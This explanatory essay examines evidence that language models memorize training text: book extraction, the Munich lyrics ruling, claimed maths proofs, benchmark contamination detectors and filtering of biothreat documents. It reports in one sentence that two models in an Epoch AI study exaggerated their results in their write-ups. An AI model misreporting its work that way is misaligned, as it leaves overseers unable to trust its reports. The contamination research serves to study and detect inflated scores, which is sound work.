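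*Harry Potter* is also unusually easy to extract. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of three other books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening, but none could continue *The Duchess War* either, even though that 2012 romance is in Books3.

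### What is known about newer models

All four of these models are now old, and later work gives a less direct picture.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study that Cooper criticised, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave extra training to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. A revised version of the paper breaks the matches down by length. When the extra training used a different author's books, 77% of the words counted as reproduced were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The headline figures therefore come mostly from very short matches. The evidence is much better for some books, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, 69% of which was covered by runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o.

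The revision also compares the test books with unrelated books to estimate how many matches occur by chance. This comparison doesn't address Cooper's objection that a detailed summary can supply the words, because the summaries weren't of the unrelated books.

Liu and colleagues also found that the three companies' models reproduced largely the same parts of the same books, which they attribute to shared training data. That is plausible, but any model would also match the books where the phrasing is predictable. The long runs of matching text are better evidence of shared training data.

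*StoryScope* (2026) looked for copying in ordinary writing by more recent models. It had five models write stories from prompts reconstructed from human stories, and checked whether each result shared a run of 13 words with the original. As a control, the researchers also paired the generated stories at random with other human stories. The share of stories flagged ranged from 0.43% for Kimi K2.5 to 1.17% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. Under a stricter test, which required a shared run of at least 30 tokens, the rates were between 0.07% and 0.32%.

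*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had GPT models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The generated papers shared almost no 13-word runs with the rest of the real papers. The few matches included titles from the prompt, a standard reference and a widely reported table of statistics. The reference and the table each have an obvious common source.

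These low rates show that models seldom recite at length when asked for something new, but not that newer models have memorized less. Before its extra training, GPT-4o never produced a run of more than 26 words from any of the 81 books in the plot-summary tests, so that measure would have suggested it had memorized almost none of *Coraline*. Tests of ordinary writing can't replace attempts to extract whole books, which nobody in these studies has made with the newer models.

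### Nine song lyrics in Munich

A song lyric may be only a couple of hundred words long, so its length does less to rule out coincidence than a novel's does. In November 2025, a German court considered a lawsuit that GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought against OpenAI over nine German lyrics. The lyrics included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and several children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski.

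LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) records as fact that the lyrics were in the training data of the models behind ChatGPT. GEMA therefore didn't need to rely on striking similarity as evidence of access.

GEMA's lawyers had asked simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then requested the chorus or a verse. The questions supplied none of the song except its title. Some went to customised versions of the chatbot that were told they were experts who knew all song lyrics. The lawyers had switched off web search in these versions, and the chatbot did not search the web in any of the tests. This ruled out the most obvious alternative to memory, that the chatbot had looked up the words.

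The answers contained changes, but the court compared them with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorized them. According to PwC's *LG München*, a summary of the ruling, the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. That inference is sound for these songs, since memorization is the only realistic explanation when access to the lyrics was established, web search was switched off and the models produced several verses in recognisable form.

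The length and complexity of the lyrics served as a baseline here, but they couldn't for every song. Suppose a song called "Happy Birthday, My Sunshine" has a chorus that repeats the title three times and ends with "today is your day". A question that names the song already supplies most of the chorus. If a model that had never seen the song would guess the rest one time in 20, a correct answer is at most 20 times as likely with memorization as without it. For an unusual second verse, the ratio could easily be in the millions.

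For a song like this, a court would need to know how often the model correctly guesses the words of similar songs it has never seen. An investigator could give the model only the titles of birthday songs released after its training ended and ask for their choruses. If the model got many of them right, its success with the disputed chorus would be weak evidence of copying.

A formulaic lyric may also borrow from an older rhyme. In that case, even proof that the lyric was in the training data wouldn't show that the output came from the lyric, because the rhyme was probably there as well. According to the judgment, researchers can use a model's probabilities to identify memorized content without seeing the training data. That method needs the same kind of control, or it will wrongly identify clichés as memorized content.

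Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich as pending in mid-2026. GEMA also sued Suno, whose AI generates music, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. That case concerns compositions, so the comparison is between tunes.

In the United States, Concord and other music publishers have been suing Anthropic over lyrics since 2023, and in January 2026 they filed a second suit alleging that the company had pirated more than 20,000 songs. Proof of the downloads would help establish access to the songs, but each lyric would still need its own evidence of memorization.

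### Does the model itself contain a copy?

When a chatbot recites a lyric, its output is a copy. The Munich court held that the model also contained a copy, even though nobody could point to a separate record of the lyric among the weights. It reasoned that the lyric was fixed in the weights and that a user could make the model output it.

The High Court in London had reached the opposite result a week earlier in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Liu and colleagues, who quote this passage, suggest that the court might have decided differently if the evidence had shown that the weights retained copies.

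The two rulings therefore conflict less than the headlines suggested. One found that a particular image model stores no pictures, which doesn't show whether a language model stores lyrics. The Munich court inferred that a language model's weights contained particular lyrics because its outputs closely matched them.

US courts have not yet decided when a model counts as containing a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper predict that the courts will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, including Stability AI and Meta, though he had no clients when the article came out.

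The functional approach suits the question of whether people could use a model in place of a book, but it can miss a lot of memorization, as GPT-4.1's refusals suggest. Llama 3.1 405B shows the problem more clearly, because Meta published versions from before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. Liu and colleagues got runs of up to 2,680 words from the earlier version. The chatbot version reproduced far less, but much of the text came back after a little extra training on Haruki Murakami's novels. A court that tested only the chatbot could conclude that it contained no copy of the text, although the text was evidently still there.

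### Matching ideas

When Ahmed and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, its near-verbatim recall was 0%. The output still described a pale shape among the trees and a young lord named Ser Waymar fighting the Others with a sword, as in the book's opening. The model didn't invent these details independently, but it could have learned them from the novel or from one of the many summaries online. A measure that counts matching words can't detect copying from either source.

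This problem is more serious for mathematical proofs, because someone can change every word and symbol of a proof without changing the argument. Many of the disputed cases involve questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are still open.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed. This was useful, but the model had not solved the problems itself.

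Other cases are harder to judge because the model wrote a proof before anybody noticed an earlier one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the 13 whose status they resolved, five had apparently new solutions and eight already had solutions in the literature. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without anyone realising. The judge thought George Harrison had copied "He's So Fine" in a similar way, without realising it.

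In January 2026 Neel Somani, a software engineer, used GPT-5.2 Pro to prove Erdős problem 281. Soon afterwards, a contributor to Bloom's site noticed that the result followed from two much older theorems, one of which Harold Davenport and Erdős had published in 1936. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had checked the new proof, considered it rather different from the older argument.

If a model's proof takes a different route from a published one, that is good evidence that the model did not copy that particular proof. It is weaker evidence that the model copied nothing, because the argument could have come from a proof of a related theorem. When the two proofs take the same route, the strength of the evidence for copying depends on how many routes there are. If nine out of ten mathematicians would find the same short argument, a match is only about 1.1 times as likely with copying as without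 it. If both proofs take the same pointless detour, or use the number 37 where any number above 5 would do, copying becomes much more likely. Checking a proof by computer doesn't help identify its source, because it shows only that the proof is correct.

### A problem with no earlier solution

The more people have worked on a problem, the less likely it is that an existing solution has been overlooked. Few people may have searched for an answer to an obscure Erdős question, but specialists had worked on the invariant subspace problem for decades.

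The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space, such as rotations and stretches. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of that rotation. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point at its centre.

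On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator without a nontrivial invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

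Claude can't have recalled this proof as a whole, because no earlier solution existed. The best-known recent claim was the opposite, a purported proof posted in 2023 by the Swedish mathematician Per Enflo that every such operator has an invariant subspace. A model that repeated it would have given the wrong answer.

Individual steps of the proof may have come from earlier work. In the 1970s and 1980s, Enflo and the British mathematician Charles Read had constructed operators without invariant subspaces on a broader class of spaces called Banach spaces. Their papers are well known, so Claude had probably trained on them or on accounts of them. A human mathematician would have read them too. Checking whether a particular step came from Enflo or Read would require comparing the constructions and looking for shared choices that an independent author would have been unlikely to make. Even if several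 steps came from earlier papers, combining them into a counterexample that specialists had failed to find would still be new.

### Inventing a method that others had already found

Researchers can also use an idea published after a model's training ended to test whether the model can produce it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI did this with a recent method for training AI models. It asked two models that had not seen the method to invent something as good, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

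Two newer models had already been exposed to the method, and they did better. Their improvement could come from recall or from greater ability, since newer models also tend to be more capable, and the comparison can't separate the two. To separate them, Epoch AI would need a newer model that had not been exposed to the method, or a second method that was new to all four models. If the newer models still did better on the second method, ability would explain at least part of their lead.

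Even the models that had access to the published method did not fully solve the task, so success can depend on being able to make an idea work as well as on having encountered it. The two models without access provide cleaner evidence because they could not have recalled the published method, though they may well have recalled older techniques.

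## Testing whether benchmark answers were seen in training

Epoch AI knew which of its four models had been exposed to the published training method. People who read a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for measuring and comparing models, usually don't know whether the model was trained on the questions, the answers or close variants of them. Popular benchmarks have been on the web for years, often with their answers. Few contain planted markers, so an investigator has to look for traces left by ordinary questions.

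### Five kinds of evidence

The most direct approach is to search the training data for text from the benchmark, usually long runs of words that also occur in a question. Companies have done this with their own data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks when it evaluated GPT-3. For Llama 2, Meta found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

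An investigator without the training data can give the model the first part of a question and check whether it continues with the rest, as in the experiments on books.

An investigator can also use membership inference, based on the probabilities the model assigns to a question's tokens. The simplest version averages the probabilities of all the tokens. A variant called Min-K% averages only the lowest ones, because an unseen question is likely to contain a few words with low probabilities.

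In 2024 Oren and colleagues proposed a test based on the order of the questions. If the order in the published file is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should give that order no more probability than any other. The investigator compares the probability of the published order with that of, say, 99 random shuffles. If the published order is the most probable, the p-value is 1/100. The shuffles are almost ideal controls because they contain the same questions. However, the test misses a model whose developer shuffled the questions before training. It can also give a false positive if the file runs from easy to hard, since a model might predict that order better even if it never trained on the file.

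An investigator can also test for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a private re-creation of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. It is difficult, however, to make the new questions exactly as hard as the old ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones. If models that never saw the old questions also drop by 10 points, only 2 points of the fall suggest contamination.

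| Evidence | What the investigator needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the training data | The training data | The model had access to the question |
| Completing a partial question | The model's output | The model memorized the question |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities, which many companies withhold | The model probably trained on the question |
| Preference for the published order | Probabilities | The model trained on the benchmark file |
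| Lower score on new questions | The model's answers | The published score overstates the model's ability |

Only the last of these measures whether contamination helped.

### Completing a question from its opening

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, applied the completion test to several sets of maths problems, including MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. The test works as follows:

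1. Cut each problem after its first 40%, 60% or 80%.
2. Give the model this opening as plain text and have it always pick the most probable next token.
3. Count a match if the continuation reproduces the rest of the problem exactly.
4. Check separately whether the continuation contains the right answer.

One truncated question ends after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, continued with the original question, which asks for how many values of n the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors. Nothing in the opening points to 2^24, so Qwen's continuation is hard to explain without memorization.

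The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly. Qwen2.5 came out before the last two sets of problems.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 55.4% | 4.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
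| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

When shown 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the 100 LiveMathBench problems. The formula that Cooper and colleagues applied to Wikipedia gives a false-positive floor of 1/101, or about 1%. If LiveMathBench problems are as hard to predict as MATH-500 problems, an exact match is about 55 times as likely on MATH-500 as on an unseen problem. This is strong evidence that the model memorized many of the MATH-500 questions.

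Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw only the first 60% of each one. This is stronger evidence that it had seen the questions than that it had seen the answers, because a model that recalls the rest of a question can then solve it in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues think the model's coherent worked solutions suggest that such solutions were in its training data. They may have been, but a model that is good at maths also writes coherent solutions to new problems.

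Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers, but researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama hardly improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training merely helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. To test this, they generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen's results on these expressions, while random rewards brought no reliable gain.

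This fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't establish it. Long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. The researchers also changed the reward for the sums from right-or-wrong to a sliding scale. Unseen competition problems would have been a better control.

### False alarms from short endings

In the table above, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when it saw 80% of each, although Llama 3.1 came out before that contest. Anand (2026) investigated such false alarms in *How Much Is Left Matters* by testing seven models on MATH-500 and on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. All seven models came out before AIME 2026, but three could have seen AIME 2025.

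| Exact matches | 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 | 3.6% | 8.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025–26 | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025–26 | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| All seven models on AIME 2025–26 | 0% | 0% | 8.6% |

With 40% or 60% of each problem shown, the models produced no false alarms in 420 attempts, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. With 80% shown, the rate was 8.6%, or 6.2% on AIME 2026 alone, and every model produced at least one false alarm. Olmo's 11% completion rate on MATH-500 is not evidence of memorization, because it completed recent AIME problems about as often.

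Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete when a model is shown the first 80% of the problem. Even when it is shown 60%, more than a third of MATH-500 problems have eight words or fewer left. Anand also used a looser measure, ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order, and flagged any score of at least 0.75. This flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25. Across the seven models, endings of at most eight words accounted for between half and three-quarters of all flags.

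Phrasing common to many problems, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", accounted for only 21% of the flags. Anand had predicted at least 30% before running the experiment. More often, the opening of a particular problem makes its ending predictable, for instance when the last words repeat a quantity that the problem has already defined.

If several unrelated models complete the same problem, its ending was probably easy to guess. Anand therefore kept a flag only if the median score of models from other families was below 0.5. After this filter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was still flagged on 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% of MATH-500 at the three lengths. A smaller Qwen2.5 model was flagged on 3.6% to 6.4%, and no other model was flagged on more than 3.4%.

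The surviving signal is good evidence that Qwen2.5 memorized some of MATH-500. It may understate how much, because a problem that every family memorized would look like one that every family could guess. Two of the three comparison families are also related to Qwen2.5. One is Alibaba's next generation of models, and the other descends from Qwen2.5-Math.

Anand recommends showing at most 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and reporting the false-positive rate on recent problems in the same style. Wu and colleagues got their figure of 54.6% by counting exact matches after showing 60% of each problem, a setting that produced no false positives in Anand's test.

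### Models descended from a contaminated one

The models descended from Qwen2.5-Math are called R1-Distill. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, made them by training Qwen2.5-Math on answers from its own, larger model, R1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while the R1-Distill model made from it completed 2.6%.

The distilled model began with weights that encoded those problems, and the extra training probably didn't remove every trace of them. But that training taught it to respond with long reasoning, which could stop it from continuing a half-finished question word for word even if what it had learned still helps it answer. Anand treats this as only a possible false negative because nobody has measured how much of the original benefit the distilled model kept.

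Distillation can also pass contamination to a student model that was previously uncontaminated. If the teacher has memorized a benchmark's answers and writes solutions to similar problems, the student may learn the answers in the teacher's words. The student would then be unlikely to complete the text of the original questions, since it was not trained on them.

The completion test can also fail for models that aren't distilled. Anand took a 15-word stretch from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough and searched for it in the training data of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. The search found 183 of the 346 stretches, but Olmo 3's flags didn't track these matches. With 60% of each problem shown, the looser measure flagged 1 of 28 problems whose stretch was in one large collection of web text, and 16 of 163 whose stretch was in neither collection that Anand searched. Olmo 3's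 developers had removed benchmark questions from some stages of its training, so the older data are only a rough guide to what it was trained on. Still, the flags seem to reflect predictable endings more than memory.

### When later training hides the signal

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated such models to test whether ten detectors could detect it. They split each of six maths and science benchmarks at random, trained models on one half with worked solutions from a stronger model, and held out the other half. The random split avoids the problem of comparing old questions with new ones.

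The table shows how often four of the detectors scored a seen question above an unseen one, averaged over the benchmarks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first two columns are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the last gives the range for four models that could already reason well when the researchers contaminated them.

| Detector | After contaminated training | After further reinforcement learning on other questions | Contamination as the last step |
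|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% | 52–66% |
| Average token probability | 75.5% | 61.3% | 55–63% |
| Least probable tokens (Min-K%) | 75.0% | 61.3% | 55–62% |
| Most probable tokens (Max-K%) | 69.8% | 52.4% | 51–59% |

The other detectors did little better than chance on average from the start, apart from one that also used a reference model.

Reinforcement learning weakened the signal because it made the model more confident on unseen questions too. This shrank the gap between seen and unseen questions that these detectors depend on. With more reinforcement learning, the detectors that used only the model's probabilities fell to roughly 50%.

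After reinforcement learning, the model still benefited from having trained on the benchmark questions, so it had not simply forgotten them. Before reinforcement learning, its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model that had the same kind of training without the benchmark questions. After both had reinforcement learning on other questions, the scores were 45.6% and 40.5%, so the advantage shrank from about 9 points to 5. Even with that remaining advantage, a detector might have found almost no evidence that the model had seen the questions.

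Contamination was even harder to detect when it was the final step, although it raised the four models' average scores by 3 to 12 points. The detectors had to use solutions the contaminated model wrote itself, because an outsider wouldn't have the ones it trained on. A model that can reason may solve a problem differently each time, so it doesn't have to reproduce any particular solution. The contaminated model's probabilities rose by about the same amount on both halves of the benchmark.

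That last result implies that some of the gain is ability rather than copying, though perhaps ability at one narrow kind of exam. If practice on half of the questions also makes a model better at the half it never saw, the model has learned something general, as a student does from past papers.

The benchmarks in this experiment vary greatly in size. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the experiment compares 15 seen problems with 15 unseen ones. With so few, a detector can easily look good or bad by luck. The averages are more reliable than any single result.

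### Audits with little data and imperfect controls

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on models whose developers had disclosed what they trained on. All three pool many questions, since a single question gives only a weak signal:

- Dataset inference combines several probability scores and tests whether they are higher for the suspect questions than for comparison questions that the model hasn't seen.
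- Post-hoc dataset inference does the same with artificial comparison text, which another language model writes.
- CoDeC shows the model one question from a benchmark before another. An example usually helps a model predict the next question, but it may not help if the model has already trained on the benchmark.

The table shows how many of their conclusions were correct. For CoDeC, an inconclusive result counts as wrong.

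| Models | Dataset inference | Post-hoc dataset inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, small research models | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish-language models | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |

Altogether, 201 of 335 conclusions (60%) were correct. OLMo 2 had trained on only one of the six sets of questions in its row. Always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15 of the 18 cases, which is better than both dataset inference and CoDeC did.

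Dataset inference did well on Pythia because the researchers could compare training text with very similar text that the models had not seen. Such text is rarely available for a benchmark. Many benchmarks have a training set that developers may use and a test set that they should not train on, so an investigator might use the test set for comparison. Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with two benchmarks, and OLMo 2 had not trained on either part of them. Dataset inference still flagged the training set as seen for all three sizes of the model, probably because the two parts differ in difficulty or style. An investigator who makes the same comparison for a commercial model could wrongly accuse its developer of cheating.

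Post-hoc dataset inference is meant to solve this problem, but a benchmark contains too little text to train a model to imitate it convincingly. A model trained on 2,000 documents produced such unnatural text that a program could usually distinguish it from the real text without using the suspect model. With far more training data, the imitations became nearly indistinguishable from the real text, and the method's correct conclusions on the Pythia models rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

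CoDeC gave nearly the same score to a benchmark's training and test sets. It can suggest that a model knows this kind of question well, but it can't distinguish legitimate training on the training set from training on the test set. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it to compare many models on one benchmark and look for outliers.

*BenchChecker* (2026) reports more encouraging results in detecting contamination in benchmarks where models fix bugs in real software. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on one of these, SWE-bench Verified, because of contamination concerns. The detector needs only the model's written output. It ranked a seen problem above an unseen one about 90% of the time, with a false-positive rate below 10%. That would be useful for choosing problems to investigate, but even a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 25 problems in a clean benchmark of 500.

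### A clean result may mean very little

A detector can also find nothing because the benchmark is too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate roughly how many questions an investigator needs:

questions needed ≈ (2.486 / (a × e))²

Here a is the share of the benchmark the model saw in training. The detector's strength, e, is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for unseen questions. The constant 2.486 gives an 80% chance of detecting contamination with a 5% false-positive rate.

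According to the formula, a detector with a strength of 0.5 needs about 25 questions if the model saw the whole benchmark, and about 2,500 if it saw a tenth of it. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the same detector would probably detect exposure only if the model had seen at least 22% of them.

These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if the investigator already knew how the model scores on unseen questions. In Shihab and colleagues' tests, the formula also did badly when it gave a small number of questions, and simulating the planned test worked better. Still, halving the share of questions that the model saw quadruples the number an investigator needs. An auditor who reports "no evidence of contamination" should also report how much contamination the test could have detected.

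### How much exposure raises a score

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how many points a model gains from having seen benchmark answers in training, which neither a search of the training data nor a perfect detector would reveal. In each of its 2,048 new programming tasks, the model chooses one of four values. Only a private list determines which value is correct, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess.

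Singh split the tasks in half and trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half. For every task, then, one version saw the answer and the other didn't. The two versions were otherwise trained equivalently, so neither task difficulty nor the extra training can explain the difference between them.

| Model | Type of task | Correct without exposure | Correct with exposure | Gain in points |
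|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

The gains are clearly real. But assuming a model either recalls an answer or guesses among the four options, it recalled only about 4% to 14% of the answers, even though each had appeared 64 times in the training data. Finding a question in the training data is therefore poor evidence that a model answered it correctly from memory.

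The exact sizes don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks because they depend on how strongly Singh let the extra training affect the model and on the use of tasks that nobody could solve by reasoning. On a real benchmark, the same amount of memorization can also raise a weak model's score much more than a strong one's. Suppose two models each recall the answers to half of the questions, regardless of difficulty. A model that could solve 20% unaided gains 40 points, while one that could solve 90% gains only 5.

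The amount and timing of the exposure matter too. Singh cites experiments by Schaeffer and others in which the effect on maths scores depended on how many copies of the test were in the training data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Bordt and others showing that the advantage fades as a model continues training on other text. A benchmark that appeared once, early in training, may therefore have raised a model's score only a little. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the contamination came late and included full solutions.

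### Reworded questions and other routes

Removing exact copies of a benchmark from the training data may leave paraphrases and translations behind. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Yang and others trained a model with 13 billion weights on rephrased test questions. Filters that look for shared runs of words missed these questions, yet training on them raised the model's performance to the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A Polish translation might share only names and numbers with the English original.

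Completion tests can also miss paraphrased questions, because a model that trained on a paraphrase won't necessarily complete the original sentence. Detectors that use probabilities do a little better. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on exact questions, on paraphrases and on questions with the words shuffled. The exact questions left the strongest signal, followed by the paraphrases and then the shuffled versions. The researchers also found an apparent signal from training on the answers alone, but the same comparison showed a similar difference in models that had trained on none of the questions.

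Searching for similar meanings instead of similar words would find more paraphrases, but it would also raise the false-positive rate, because people can independently write the same question, such as which human chromosome is the smallest.

Singh also tested reworded tasks. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points after a paraphrase, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after a deeper change that renamed each task's fields. However, every version kept the identifying key that the model had learned to associate with the answer. The experiment shows that a model can use a memorized answer when the wording around the key changes. It doesn't test whether a model would recognize a reworded question without such a key.

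Angulo and colleagues usefully suggest counting a question as leaked if keeping the benchmark private would have kept it out of the training data. This includes paraphrases and translations, since somebody had to see the original to make them. Privacy would not have helped with a medical benchmark whose questions came from published case reports, because a model could learn the answers from the reports themselves. The reports are then a common source for the benchmark and the model's output. Recalling them inflates the score if the benchmark is meant to test diagnosis of unfamiliar patients, but not if it is meant to test medical knowledge.

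A new question can also follow an old template. Angulo and colleagues mention models that did well on new word problems but often failed when someone changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. They recommend choosing such changes before the test and reporting scores on both the original and changed problems.

Finally, a model that can use tools may find the answers during the test, on the web or in files left in the test environment, such as a program's version history that already includes the bug fix. The tests described above could then correctly find no sign of the answers in the training data, so an investigator would have to read the record of what the model did.

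## Telling recalled dangerous information from derived information

A model that answers an exam question from memory deserves less credit than one that works the answer out. But a correct answer to a dangerous question does the same immediate harm either way, because the person who asked now has the information. A filter that blocks dangerous answers can therefore ignore whether the model recalled or derived them.

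Developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model need to know whether it recalls its answers or derives them. If the model can only recite a dangerous procedure, they can remove the documents that describe it from the training data. If the model can work out the procedure from ordinary textbooks, removing those documents won't be enough, and removing the textbooks too would make the model much less useful to medical students. The distinction also affects what developers can predict from a safety test. A model that has memorized the answers to ten dangerous questions may be unable to answer an eleventh, whereas a model that worked out all ten has a good chance of answering it correctly.

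A person can calculate 37 × 43 without having seen the answer, but can't work out a stranger's phone number by reasoning. Dangerous knowledge probably includes facts of both kinds. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI safety methods could help censors, claims that a model can't generate information missing from its main training data unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This is true of phone numbers but too strong in general, because Claude solved the invariant subspace problem although no training document contained a solution.

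### Training without the dangerous documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text and scientific papers, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that experts consider related to such threats but harmless in itself.

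A program flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training data. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it removed a flagged document only if a classifier also judged it to be on the topic. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so filtering didn't reduce the amount of training.

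| Training data | Questions guessable from the options | Other questions | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Random guessing would score about 25% in every column. For the "options hidden" column, the researchers left the options out of the prompt, calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, and took the most probable as its choice.

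The first column shows how easily a test can overstate what a model knows. Three other models got 405 of the 1,273 questions right from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full test. A model can therefore look dangerous just because it is good at multiple-choice tests. WMDP-Bio has also been public since March 2024, so newer models may have memorized some of its answers.

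On the other questions, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown, and nearly all of it when they were hidden. The hidden-options score is probably the better measure of knowledge, since the model can't use the options as hints. The remaining lead on the multiple-choice version could come from such hints, general biology knowledge, or relevant documents that the filter missed. Extra practice with the multiple-choice format raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about 2 points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

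The experiment is good evidence that the models' knowledge depended on the removed documents. It is weaker evidence that the models couldn't have worked out the answers, because the filter also removed much of the background they would have needed. In tests, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were about something else. To test derivation directly, researchers would need to remove only the documents that state an answer, keep the textbooks, and check whether the model still gets the answer right.

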